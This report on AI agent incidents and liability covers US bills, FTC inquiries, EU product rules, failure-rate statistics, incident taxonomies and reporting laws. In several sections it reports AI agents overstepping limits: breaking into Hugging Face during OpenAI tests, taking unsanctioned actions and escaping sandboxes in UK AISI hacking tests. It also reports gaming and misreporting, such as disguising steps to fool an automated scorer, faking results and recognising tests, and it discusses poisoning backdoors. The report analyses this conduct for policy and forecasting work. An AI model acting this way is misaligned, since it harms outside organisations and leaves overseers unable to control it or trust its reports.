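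*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) summarises the main provisions of a bill from US senators that would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or losses. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

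The developer rule would remove most of the intent problem. Leading developers test their models' hacking ability and publish the results, so they would nearly always meet the knowledge condition. Most cases would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is a question of negligence, and "should have known" is a low standard for a crime. Hawley had announced a bill about reckless design, and recklessness would be harder to prove than negligence. Courts would also have to decide what counts as reasonable when a developer switches off safeguards to measure a model's abilities.

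This rule would apply to a break-in whether the cause was a flawed reward, poisoned data or an emergent aim. The cause would still matter, because a measure that is reasonable against one cause may be useless against another. The rule would not help the furniture maker, because its agent had permission to use the account it used.

Hawley had earlier introduced the AI LEAD Act with the Democrat Dick Durbin. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product-liability claims over them, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. This would settle the preliminary question of whether software is a product, on which US courts have not agreed. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls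 out AI liability proposal*). Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### The FTC and the tool that nobody blames

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can act against unfair business practices that cause consumers substantial harm they can't reasonably avoid, whether or not the company meant to cause it.

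FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson refuses to treat AI agents as actors in their own right. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he said that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he also criticised humanlike language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability.

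Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed holding a developer liable. The FTC had penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the FTC had to prove substantial and unavoidable injury, and that punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool would discourage innovation. The FTC withdrew the order against Rytr in 2025, when he was chairman.

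Ferguson's two positions are compatible if liability depends on what caused the failure. Rytr's tool could do harm only if a customer chose to deceive people, so it is a hostile-user case. OpenAI gave its own agents the task that led to the Hugging Face attack, so it was both developer and user. Ferguson has suggested that developers who instruct agents in security tests should be liable if those tests end in hacks, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

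The tool comparison is less helpful when more than one party has shaped what the agent does. The furniture maker told its agent to clear overdue invoices, and the developer had trained it with a score that rewarded any payment, so both had in effect told the tool what to do. An emergent aim is a harder case because nobody told the tool to pursue it. Ferguson is right that if we refuse to blame the agent, we can hold only people and companies responsible, but that doesn't determine how to divide the responsibility among them.

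On 30 September an FTC official said that the agency would demand information and compel testimony from executives at AI organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used METR to investigate incidents. The Milwaukee Sun calls the FTC's inquiry the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. An inquiry can end without a case, and to bring one the FTC would have to connect the break-ins to consumer harm. It has some experience with this because it has acted against companies that failed to protect consumers' data.

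Ferguson wants to try existing laws before Congress writes new ones. His remark that "audit trails tell the real story" gives companies a reason to record who assigned a task, what the agent had permission to do and which limits applied.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has had product-liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*). The new version, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) compares the seller of an AI tool to a kettle manufacturer, who is liable for a dangerous kettle even without having been careless.

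A directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries are late. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. Until a country changes its law, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company.

The furniture maker would get nothing under these rules, because only people can claim, not companies. Article 6 covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money paid to a stranger, or property and data used only for work.

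A family would have a stronger claim if an AI agent controlling its heating overheated the boiler and started a fire that destroyed the kitchen. The family must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the fire, but not how the defect arose. It could therefore win whether the agent's data was poisoned, the agent was scored only on keeping rooms warm, or it had acquired an aim of its own. Under Article 10, a court can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

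The manufacturer could still be liable if a hacker was involved. Under Article 13, a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. Poor cybersecurity can make a product defective, and so can a missing security update while the manufacturer still controls the software. If the hacker got in through a flaw that an update should have closed, the manufacturer would have to compensate the family in full and then try to recover the money from the hacker.

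The cause matters more when the manufacturer uses the defence in Article 11. The manufacturer escapes liability if the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control could not have revealed the defect, so its own ignorance is no excuse. The defence would rarely cover a badly chosen score, because testing can expose it. It is more likely to cover a dormant backdoor or a concealed aim. Researchers have known for years that both are possible, but a manufacturer could argue that no existing method would have found the one in its product. Courts will have to decide how specific the knowledge must be, and their answer could determine whether the directive covers the failures that are hardest to detect.

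The directive also probably wouldn't cover an incident like OpenAI's, even if people in Europe suffered the damage, because the research model was never on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how the recent incidents have intensified debate about who should pay for harm during testing.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have filled some of these gaps. It would have kept national fault rules but made them easier to use, by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's behaviour. Both individuals and companies could have used it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are now split over whether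 to bring such rules back.

### Should victims have to prove the cause?

Fault-based liability gives developers a reason to diagnose failures correctly. A developer that finds and fixes a flawed reward function can show that it took care, and a company that took all reasonable care pays no damages. But victims also need a diagnosis to prove fault, and the developer usually holds most of the evidence.

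This can leave developers with too little reason to be careful. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of causing $30 million of damage to outsiders, an expected loss of $1.5 million, and a $1 million monitoring system would remove the risk. The system costs less than the expected harm it prevents, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent by a common economic test. But if victims can prove the omission only half the time, the developer expects to pay $750,000 in damages and saves money by leaving the system out. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove the omission, so the developer expects to pay the full $1.5 million and installs the system.

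Fault rules can also make investigation risky. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision about safeguards, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. But the same document can prove that staff knew about a danger and went ahead. Strict liability reduces this risk, since the company pays whether or not it was at fault and benefits from finding the cause before the next incident.

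The argument for holding developers strictly liable is weakest when a hostile user causes the harm. A developer often cannot distinguish a criminal's request from an honest one, and it would have to pay for crimes committed with a tool that most customers use properly. The publisher of an open-weight model could not withdraw it. Ferguson made essentially this objection in the Rytr case. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI nevertheless recommended, in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, that Congress consider strict liability for malicious use of stolen or openly published models. As an alternative, he suggested a duty to keep model weights secure.

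Arnold more firmly recommends strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Like Ohm, he would choose the rule by the kind of harm, so victims would not have to establish the type of failure to know which rule applied. The reasoning is that some harms are so serious that whoever creates the risk should bear the cost. However, damages for the largest of these harms could exceed everything a developer owns, and a company that cannot pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent it. So strict liability would work better if developers also had to carry insurance.

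The cause would still matter, because companies would argue over who should finally pay. The EU directive already works this way. If several companies are liable for the kitchen fire, the family can recover the whole sum from any one of them, such as the firm that sold the heating agent under its own brand. That firm can then seek a contribution from the model's developer, but it may have to show whether the fault lay in the training data, the score or its own settings. Companies can do this much more easily than the family can, because they have the logs and can afford the experts.

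## What does each kind of failure tell a forecaster?

An insurer that covers AI developers has to forecast how many failures will happen next year and what they will cost. Last year's total is a poor guide because attackers cause some failures and badly written tasks cause others, and the frequencies of these two kinds can change at very different rates.

### What drives each type

The amount of hostile use depends on how many people want to do harm, which models they can get, and how much of the work those models can do. Attackers also react to countermeasures. If a developer bans a group of thieves and they switch to an open-weight model, that developer will record fewer incidents, but the total number of thefts may not fall. A single group can cause many incidents, as when spies used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, so the yearly count can change sharply when one group starts or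 stops.

The risk of poisoning depends mainly on how many outsiders can add to the training data. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of poisoning a model trained on the public web, while few people can alter a bank's private records. Larger training sets don't offer much protection, since about 250 documents were enough at every model size Souly and colleagues tested. The effects can also take years to appear. An attacker might publish documents in 2026 that enter a model in 2027 and have no visible effect until somebody uses the trigger in 2028.

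Specification failures increase with use, because people can get the instructions, scores or permissions wrong in each new deployment. An agent that works alone for a day also has more chances to do damage than one that asks for approval every few minutes.

Emergent goals depend on what a model can do and how its developer trained it. How often they appear can change suddenly when a developer releases a new model, and every copy of that model has the same tendencies. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that this kind of misalignment can be highly correlated, so that when one agent starts to misbehave, others are likely to follow. An insurer can cope with ten thousand unrelated mistakes over a year much more easily than ten thousand copies of a model failing in the same week.

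### A total that doubles

In this invented example, the number of "rogue" incidents doubles in a year:

| Failure type | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile user | 30 | 50 |
| Data poisoning | 4 | 4 |
| Specification failure | 56 | 140 |
| Emergent goal-directed behaviour | 10 | 6 |
| **Total** | **100** | **200** |

Rogue AI incidents doubled, mostly because specification failures increased, while incidents in which AI systems developed goals of their own fell by 40%. A newspaper could truthfully report the doubling, but many readers would wrongly conclude that AI systems were increasingly developing their own goals. The rise in specification failures doesn't show that agents got worse, either. If agents did 10 million tasks in the first year and 40 million in the second, the rate of these failures fell from 5.6 per million tasks to 3.5.

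The total is still useful for staffing a helpline for victims. It is much less useful for predicting year 3, which requires separate estimates of how many attackers there will be, how much people will use agents and how developers will train the next models.

### Rates from the UK institute's tests

Most published failure counts lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests of July 2026 are an exception. The institute ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 43 of the 122 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, and five other models in the remaining 44. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

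| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |

A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time, if the runs are independent. The intervals for Mythos 5 and Sol overlap slightly, but the difference is probably real. If both models had been equally likely to misbehave, there would have been only about a 2% chance of Sol having at most one of the ten bad runs.

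The last row uses the "rule of three". If a model misbehaves at a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. With 44 clean runs, the upper limit on the rate is 3/44, or about 7%. This limit applies to the five models as a group. If each had about nine runs, a model that misbehaved a quarter of the time would still have had a 7.5% chance of a clean record (0.75⁹).

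UK AISI also counted 19 separate unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. No unsanctioned actions occurred in 34 of the 43 runs, so the average of 0.4 actions per run (17 divided by 43) is not the share of runs that went wrong. Most of the 19 actions were steps in one agent's attempt to get malicious code into a project, so counting them as independent events would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

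Even the runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. If the 43 runs were only as informative as 20 independent ones, the interval for Mythos 5 would widen to about 9% to 43%.

None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use, because the agents were doing hacking tasks with open internet access and no filters. UK AISI writes that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts". The 21% figure can't be reliably adjusted using OpenAI's finding that its production set-up reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, because OpenAI measured that reduction in a different test, with its own models. The adjusted figure, about 0.2%, would also still be a rate for hacking tasks, and the tests provide no figure for an agent that pays invoices.

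### What public counts measure

Anthropic's search of its own records shows how much an estimated failure rate depends on which transcripts are counted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. In August, it found relevant transcripts that the scan had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious.

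Three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because most of the transcripts Anthropic added were ones in which a break-in was very unlikely, not because Claude behaved better. The first rate is more useful for forecasting hacking tests, though it also combines tests that had internet access with tests that only might have had it.

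Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to count incidents among the public. For *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), they searched X for posts that contained a screenshot or shared chat and seemed to show an AI system behaving badly. They collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. One AI model removed the obviously irrelevant ones, and another scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents with a score of at least 5.

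The title sounds more serious than the typical incident. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. An incident could also qualify as "scheming-related" if the system openly ignored what its user wanted. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it.

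The 698 incidents also have mixed causes. The scoring rules were supposed to exclude jailbreaks and deliberate misuse, but the examples include an agent managing a cryptocurrency fund that a stranger manipulated into sending him about $270,000 in tokens. In another case, a user told Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache and it erased an entire drive, which looks like an ordinary error combined with excessive permissions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that limited ability may explain the most damaging cases better than scheming does.

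They found that monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. More online discussion of AI misconduct therefore can't easily explain the whole rise. But several new agents came out during those months. If people gave agents three times as many tasks and users became 1.6 times as likely to post good evidence of a failure, incidents would rise almost fivefold even if agents misbehaved no more often per task. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept explanations of this kind, and say that estimating a model's tendency to scheme would require knowing the number of interactions in which it could have schemed but didn't.

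Reporting habits distort the apparent frequency of incidents as well as the trend. People who post about AI on X are often programmers, so coding agents are probably overrepresented. Confidentiality rules stop many professionals from posting, and users who don't realise an agent has deceived them can't report it. The study is good evidence that certain behaviours happen outside laboratories, but much weaker evidence of how common they are or how quickly they are increasing.

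In August, The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported more than 300 cases for July from the same project. The headline compares July with June, but July's figure may show no increase from the 319 incidents in the month to 12 March, unless the project changed its method in between. OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, which may have made people more likely to notice and post about misbehaving agents.

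Surveys of companies also may not show how many failures occurred or how serious they were. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that TechRadar links to Dataiku, which sells AI software to businesses. The headline figure counts firms that say they have had at least one such experience, so a firm with one misdirected email counts as much as a firm with fifty deleted databases. Managers also have to decide what "gone rogue" means, and some may include ordinary errors.

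The share of affected firms also depends heavily on how much they use agents. If one agent task in 1,000 goes wrong, a firm that runs 700 tasks has about a 50% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰), and a firm that runs 7,000 is almost certain to have one. "Over half of firms" is therefore compatible with agents that work properly 99.9% of the time, and the share would keep rising with use even if the agents got somewhat better. This arithmetic is the same whoever runs the survey, although a seller of AI software may have a commercial interest in an alarming figure.

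### When a small incident is a warning

A warning shot is a minor incident that reveals a danger before the danger causes a disaster. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that OpenAI used the term for the Hugging Face break-in. Whether an incident counts as a warning shot depends on which disaster people are worried about.

To judge how much an incident should change a forecast, a forecaster can estimate how much more likely it would be if the danger were real than if it weren't. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's models have a general tendency to deceive people, one that will persist in more powerful versions. Then one of the developer's agents fakes its results in three unrelated jobs. The forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if the tendency exists and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The evidence is four times as likely if the tendency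 exists, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, and the probability from 10% to 31%.

Now suppose the incident is a burglary in which a thief told the same model to break into a shop's computers. A model that follows instructions would have helped whether or not it had a tendency to deceive people, so the forecaster should keep the estimate at 10%, though the burglary is still a good reason to expect more burglaries.

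The attempt on Monterrey's water utility is a warning about attacks on water supplies. The passwords failed, but the same attacker might succeed with a better model or at a less careful utility. The attempt provides almost no evidence about AI systems with aims of their own. The PocketOS deletion is a warning to a hospital that gives its agent an equally broad access token, but not to one whose system delays every deletion by 48 hours.

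The UK institute's incident is fairly strong evidence that agents may deceive outsiders when a task is hard. It is weaker evidence that agents may turn against their supervisors, because the agents did not interfere with the institute's own systems.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare minor incidents to near misses in aviation, which help investigators prevent crashes. The comparison works well for specification failures, where the same mistake can cause a small loss or a large one. It may not work for concealed aims, because an agent that behaves well until it has a good chance of success would cause few near misses. A year with few incidents would therefore be only slightly reassuring. If a forecaster thought there was a 10% chance that such an agent was in use, and such a year was 80% likely with the agent and 95% likely without it, the estimate would fall only to about 9%.

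### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic judged in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It also makes claims about the models' alignment and the company's safeguards.

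METR's reviewers agreed with the conclusion but gave much less weight to some of the reasons (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

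The reason the risk is low matters as much to a forecaster as the conclusion that it is low. If training has reliably given the models good aims, the risk may stay low as they improve, but if the models just can't do much harm undetected yet, it will probably rise as they improve unless something else changes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. Avoiding detection is a different skill, but it would be surprising if it did not improve at all while the other improved that quickly. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies will change suddenly in larger models.

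A low estimate can therefore go out of date before anything has gone wrong. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives a related example. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from AI-driven research was low for the models of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Better behaviour in tests may not mean lower risk. If newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of their training, misconduct should also fall in real use, but if they recognised the test, only the measured rate will fall. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. A forecaster can reasonably accept METR's estimate of "low" risk for last July and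 still give a much wider range for next July.

### Wording a forecasting question

"Will there be a major rogue AI incident in 2027?" is a bad forecasting question, because people could agree on everything that happened that year and still disagree about the answer. "How many rogue AI incidents will there be?" is worse, because the answer also depends on what counts as one incident. A forecaster could count the UK institute's case as one incident, as ten (one per run) or as 19 (one per action). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents through news coverage, recorded the study of nearly 700 cases as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

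A better question names the event, the source that will settle it and two dates, one for the event and a later one for the evidence:

*Will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google state in a public report, by 30 June 2028, that during 2027 an AI agent it was testing entered another organisation's computer system without permission, when nobody had told the agent to target that organisation?*

The later deadline matters because companies can be slow to find incidents. Anthropic didn't discover its January 2026 break-in until August, so a question about January that closed in June would have had the wrong answer. The wording also leaves out "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned", because people could argue indefinitely about what they mean. The cause belongs in a separate question, such as whether the company's report will name an impossible task or a flawed reward as a contributing factor.

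Applying the draft to past cases helps find gaps. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly have counted. The UK incident would not, because UK AISI was running the test and the environment the agent briefly entered belonged to a member of the public who was examining its code. The author may want to include cases like this, and should decide before anyone makes a forecast.

When a question is resolved by a company's report, the answer depends partly on whether the company finds the incident and reports it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of such a break-in, a 70% chance that the company would notice it, and an 80% chance that the company would then publish a report. The chance of a "yes" is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%. If the answer is "no", there is still about a 40% chance that a break-in happened.

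## How have public incident taxonomies shaped regulation?

Public databases collect AI failures and classify them by cause, harm, sector or other features, using schemes called incident taxonomies. The European Union and several US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents to the government. Lawmakers seem to have borrowed mostly from older safety laws and from one another, although some of the people who built the taxonomies wanted lawmakers to use them. Whether a company must file a report usually depends on how much harm an incident did, not on what caused it.

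### The main schemes

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which covers alleged harms and near harms involving AI systems. The database hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that may yet happen.

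Another taxonomy in the database, called Goals, Methods and Failures, deals with causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents it as a way to record what a system was for, how it was built and which technical fault made it fail. Outsiders are often unsure about the fault, so coders can mark it as "known" or only "potential".

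Under the OECD's 2024 definition, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". The OECD's incident monitor applies the definition to news stories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the OECD's 2025 reporting framework also covers causes. People filing a report say whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose categories such as intentional misuse, human error and overreliance on the system.

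MIT's AI Risk Repository collects risks described in other documents, rather than incidents. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) sorts these risks by entity (whether a human or an AI causes the harm), intent (whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal) and timing (before or after deployment). MIT's AI Incident Tracker now applies the same three categories to real incidents.

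Kumar and colleagues (2019), researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, developed the taxonomy with the most explicit legal aims. They had noticed that lawyers and software developers tended to treat every machine-learning failure as a traditional software attack, such as data theft, and they wanted to give lawyers and policymakers a better vocabulary. Their paper, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems*, calls a failure intentional if an adversary causes it, as in data poisoning, and unintentional if the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", as in reward hacking.

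A coder who applied these schemes to the Hugging Face break-in would probably produce entries like these:

| Scheme | Likely entry | Does it record cause? |
|---|---|---|
| CSET harm taxonomy | Tangible harm that has happened | No |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Goal: solve hacking tasks. Method: language model. Potential fault: flawed reward | Yes |
| OECD definition (2024) | Incident with harm to property | No |
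| OECD reporting framework (2025) | The same harm, with the AI as direct cause and human error as a contributing factor | Yes |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Entity: AI. Timing: mostly before deployment. Intent: unclear | Partly |
| Kumar and colleagues | Unintentional failure: reward hacking | Yes |

Intent is unclear because the agents were trying to get into Hugging Face but OpenAI was not. Under the scheme, a coder could enter either "intentional", based on the agents' goal, or "unintentional", based on the company's.

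The furniture maker's missing $40,000 is a harder test, because the loss is the same whatever caused it. Under CSET's taxonomy, all four versions of the story are a financial loss. MIT's categories distinguish them. The clerk's lie is human, intentional and after deployment, while the poisoned invoices are human, intentional and before deployment. The badly chosen score is unintentional, and an agent that hoards computing capacity is an AI pursuing a goal. But whoever records the incident has to know which version is true before choosing among these categories.

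Two of the four fit poorly in the 2019 scheme. Its adversaries attack a model to make it misclassify something, to extract its training data or to steal it, whereas the clerk gives an agent a false instruction. The scheme also has no obvious place for a persistent aim that nobody assigned. Agents of this kind barely existed when Kumar and colleagues were writing. Sidhu and colleagues describe this as a general problem. If a taxonomy isn't updated, more and more incidents end up under "other", but if it changes constantly, one year can't be compared with the next.

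### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Only some of the incidents have a recorded cause. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with entries under the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy. In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy covered the whole database.

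The main obstacle is a lack of information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor depend heavily on news articles. Journalists can usually find out who was harmed and how, but they rarely have the agent's logs or the developer's training records. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The database lists the cause as "distributional bias", which roughly means skewed training data. With inside information, an investigator might have determined whether the people who rated the chatbot's answers had received biased instructions, which a developer could fix.

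Broad categories can also hide differences that matter to an engineer. Ezell and colleagues discuss another example, in which the same model of self-driving car has two accidents with similar injuries. In one, the car fails to handle another vehicle's unexpected braking, and in the other it misidentifies a stop sign. A taxonomy could record both as collisions with the same technical cause, although they need different repairs.

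There seems to be little published research on how often independent coders put the same incident in the same category. A small difference in size between two categories in one of these databases could therefore be due as much to how coders classified the incidents as to the incidents themselves.

### Where Europe's definition came from

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to report a "serious incident", which Article 3 defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

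- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is very close to the OECD's definition, which came out in May 2024, a few weeks before the Act became law. But the European Commission's first draft of the Act already contained much of this wording in April 2021, so if either body copied the other, the OECD more likely copied the EU. The draft closely resembled the EU's 2017 law on medical devices. Both covered incidents that "might have led or might lead to any of the following" and then listed harms.

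The medical-device precedent also helps explain why the definition starts from harm. When a pacemaker injures a patient, the regulator needs to hear about it before anyone knows whether the battery, the software or the surgeon was at fault. The final AI Act dropped the words "might have led or might lead", so unlike the medical-device rules, it leaves out near misses.

The Act does mention causes elsewhere. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be protected against attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model. Kumar and colleagues listed these attacks in 2019, but security researchers were already using the same terms, so the overlap isn't evidence that the EU used their list.

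There is firmer evidence that Kumar and colleagues' scheme influenced official advice and security practice, though it comes from two documents that are not laws. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a set of recommendations for US national-security agencies, divides failures into intentional and unintentional and cites Kumar and colleagues. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) suggests treating their 11 intentional failures as candidates for the standard catalogue of software weaknesses that security teams use.

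Article 73 of the Act sets deadlines for reporting incidents that involve high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 has little practical effect until those rules apply.

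### How California's definition spread

The origins of California's law are easier to trace because its drafters named their main source, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published the report in June 2025. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would decide how to manage risks but would have to disclose what they did so that others could check. It also proposed a public registry of AI incidents like those for aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel.

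Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments to the bill SB 53 that he said drew on the group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). A California State Assembly committee analysis that July lists further amendments from the same report. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's law inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law. The New York legislature passed an earlier version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with a definition tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues describe how the final version, amended in 2026, adopted California's definition instead. The amended act takes effect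 in January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Illinois also uses California's definition.

The documented borrowing began with a policy report and continued from one state to the next. The public record doesn't show that California took its categories from CSET, the OECD or MIT, although all three had already published their schemes and the drafters could have read them.

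### Did OpenAI have to report the July attack?

SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES, within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

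| Kind of incident | Further condition | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | No injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Far too little harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No injury |
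| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Not in a test designed to elicit this, and evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three kinds plainly don't cover the attack on Hugging Face. If hundreds of agents escape from a sandbox and break into a company but nobody is hurt, the incident isn't a reportable loss of control under the law. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener described an earlier version of the bill as covering "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", with no mention of injury.

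The fourth kind requires no harm, but OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it met every part of the definition. The model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". When Arnold and Llerena examined this in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. The investigation published in August found that some agents had disguised their steps, mostly to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI ran the scorer, so this was arguably deception of the developer. But the agents rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, and the scorer may not count as "controls or monitoring".

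The deception must also have happened "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion by describing it as expressly covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena also think the attack arguably meets this condition. If every test were exempt, the law would miss most misconduct by models that a company hasn't released.

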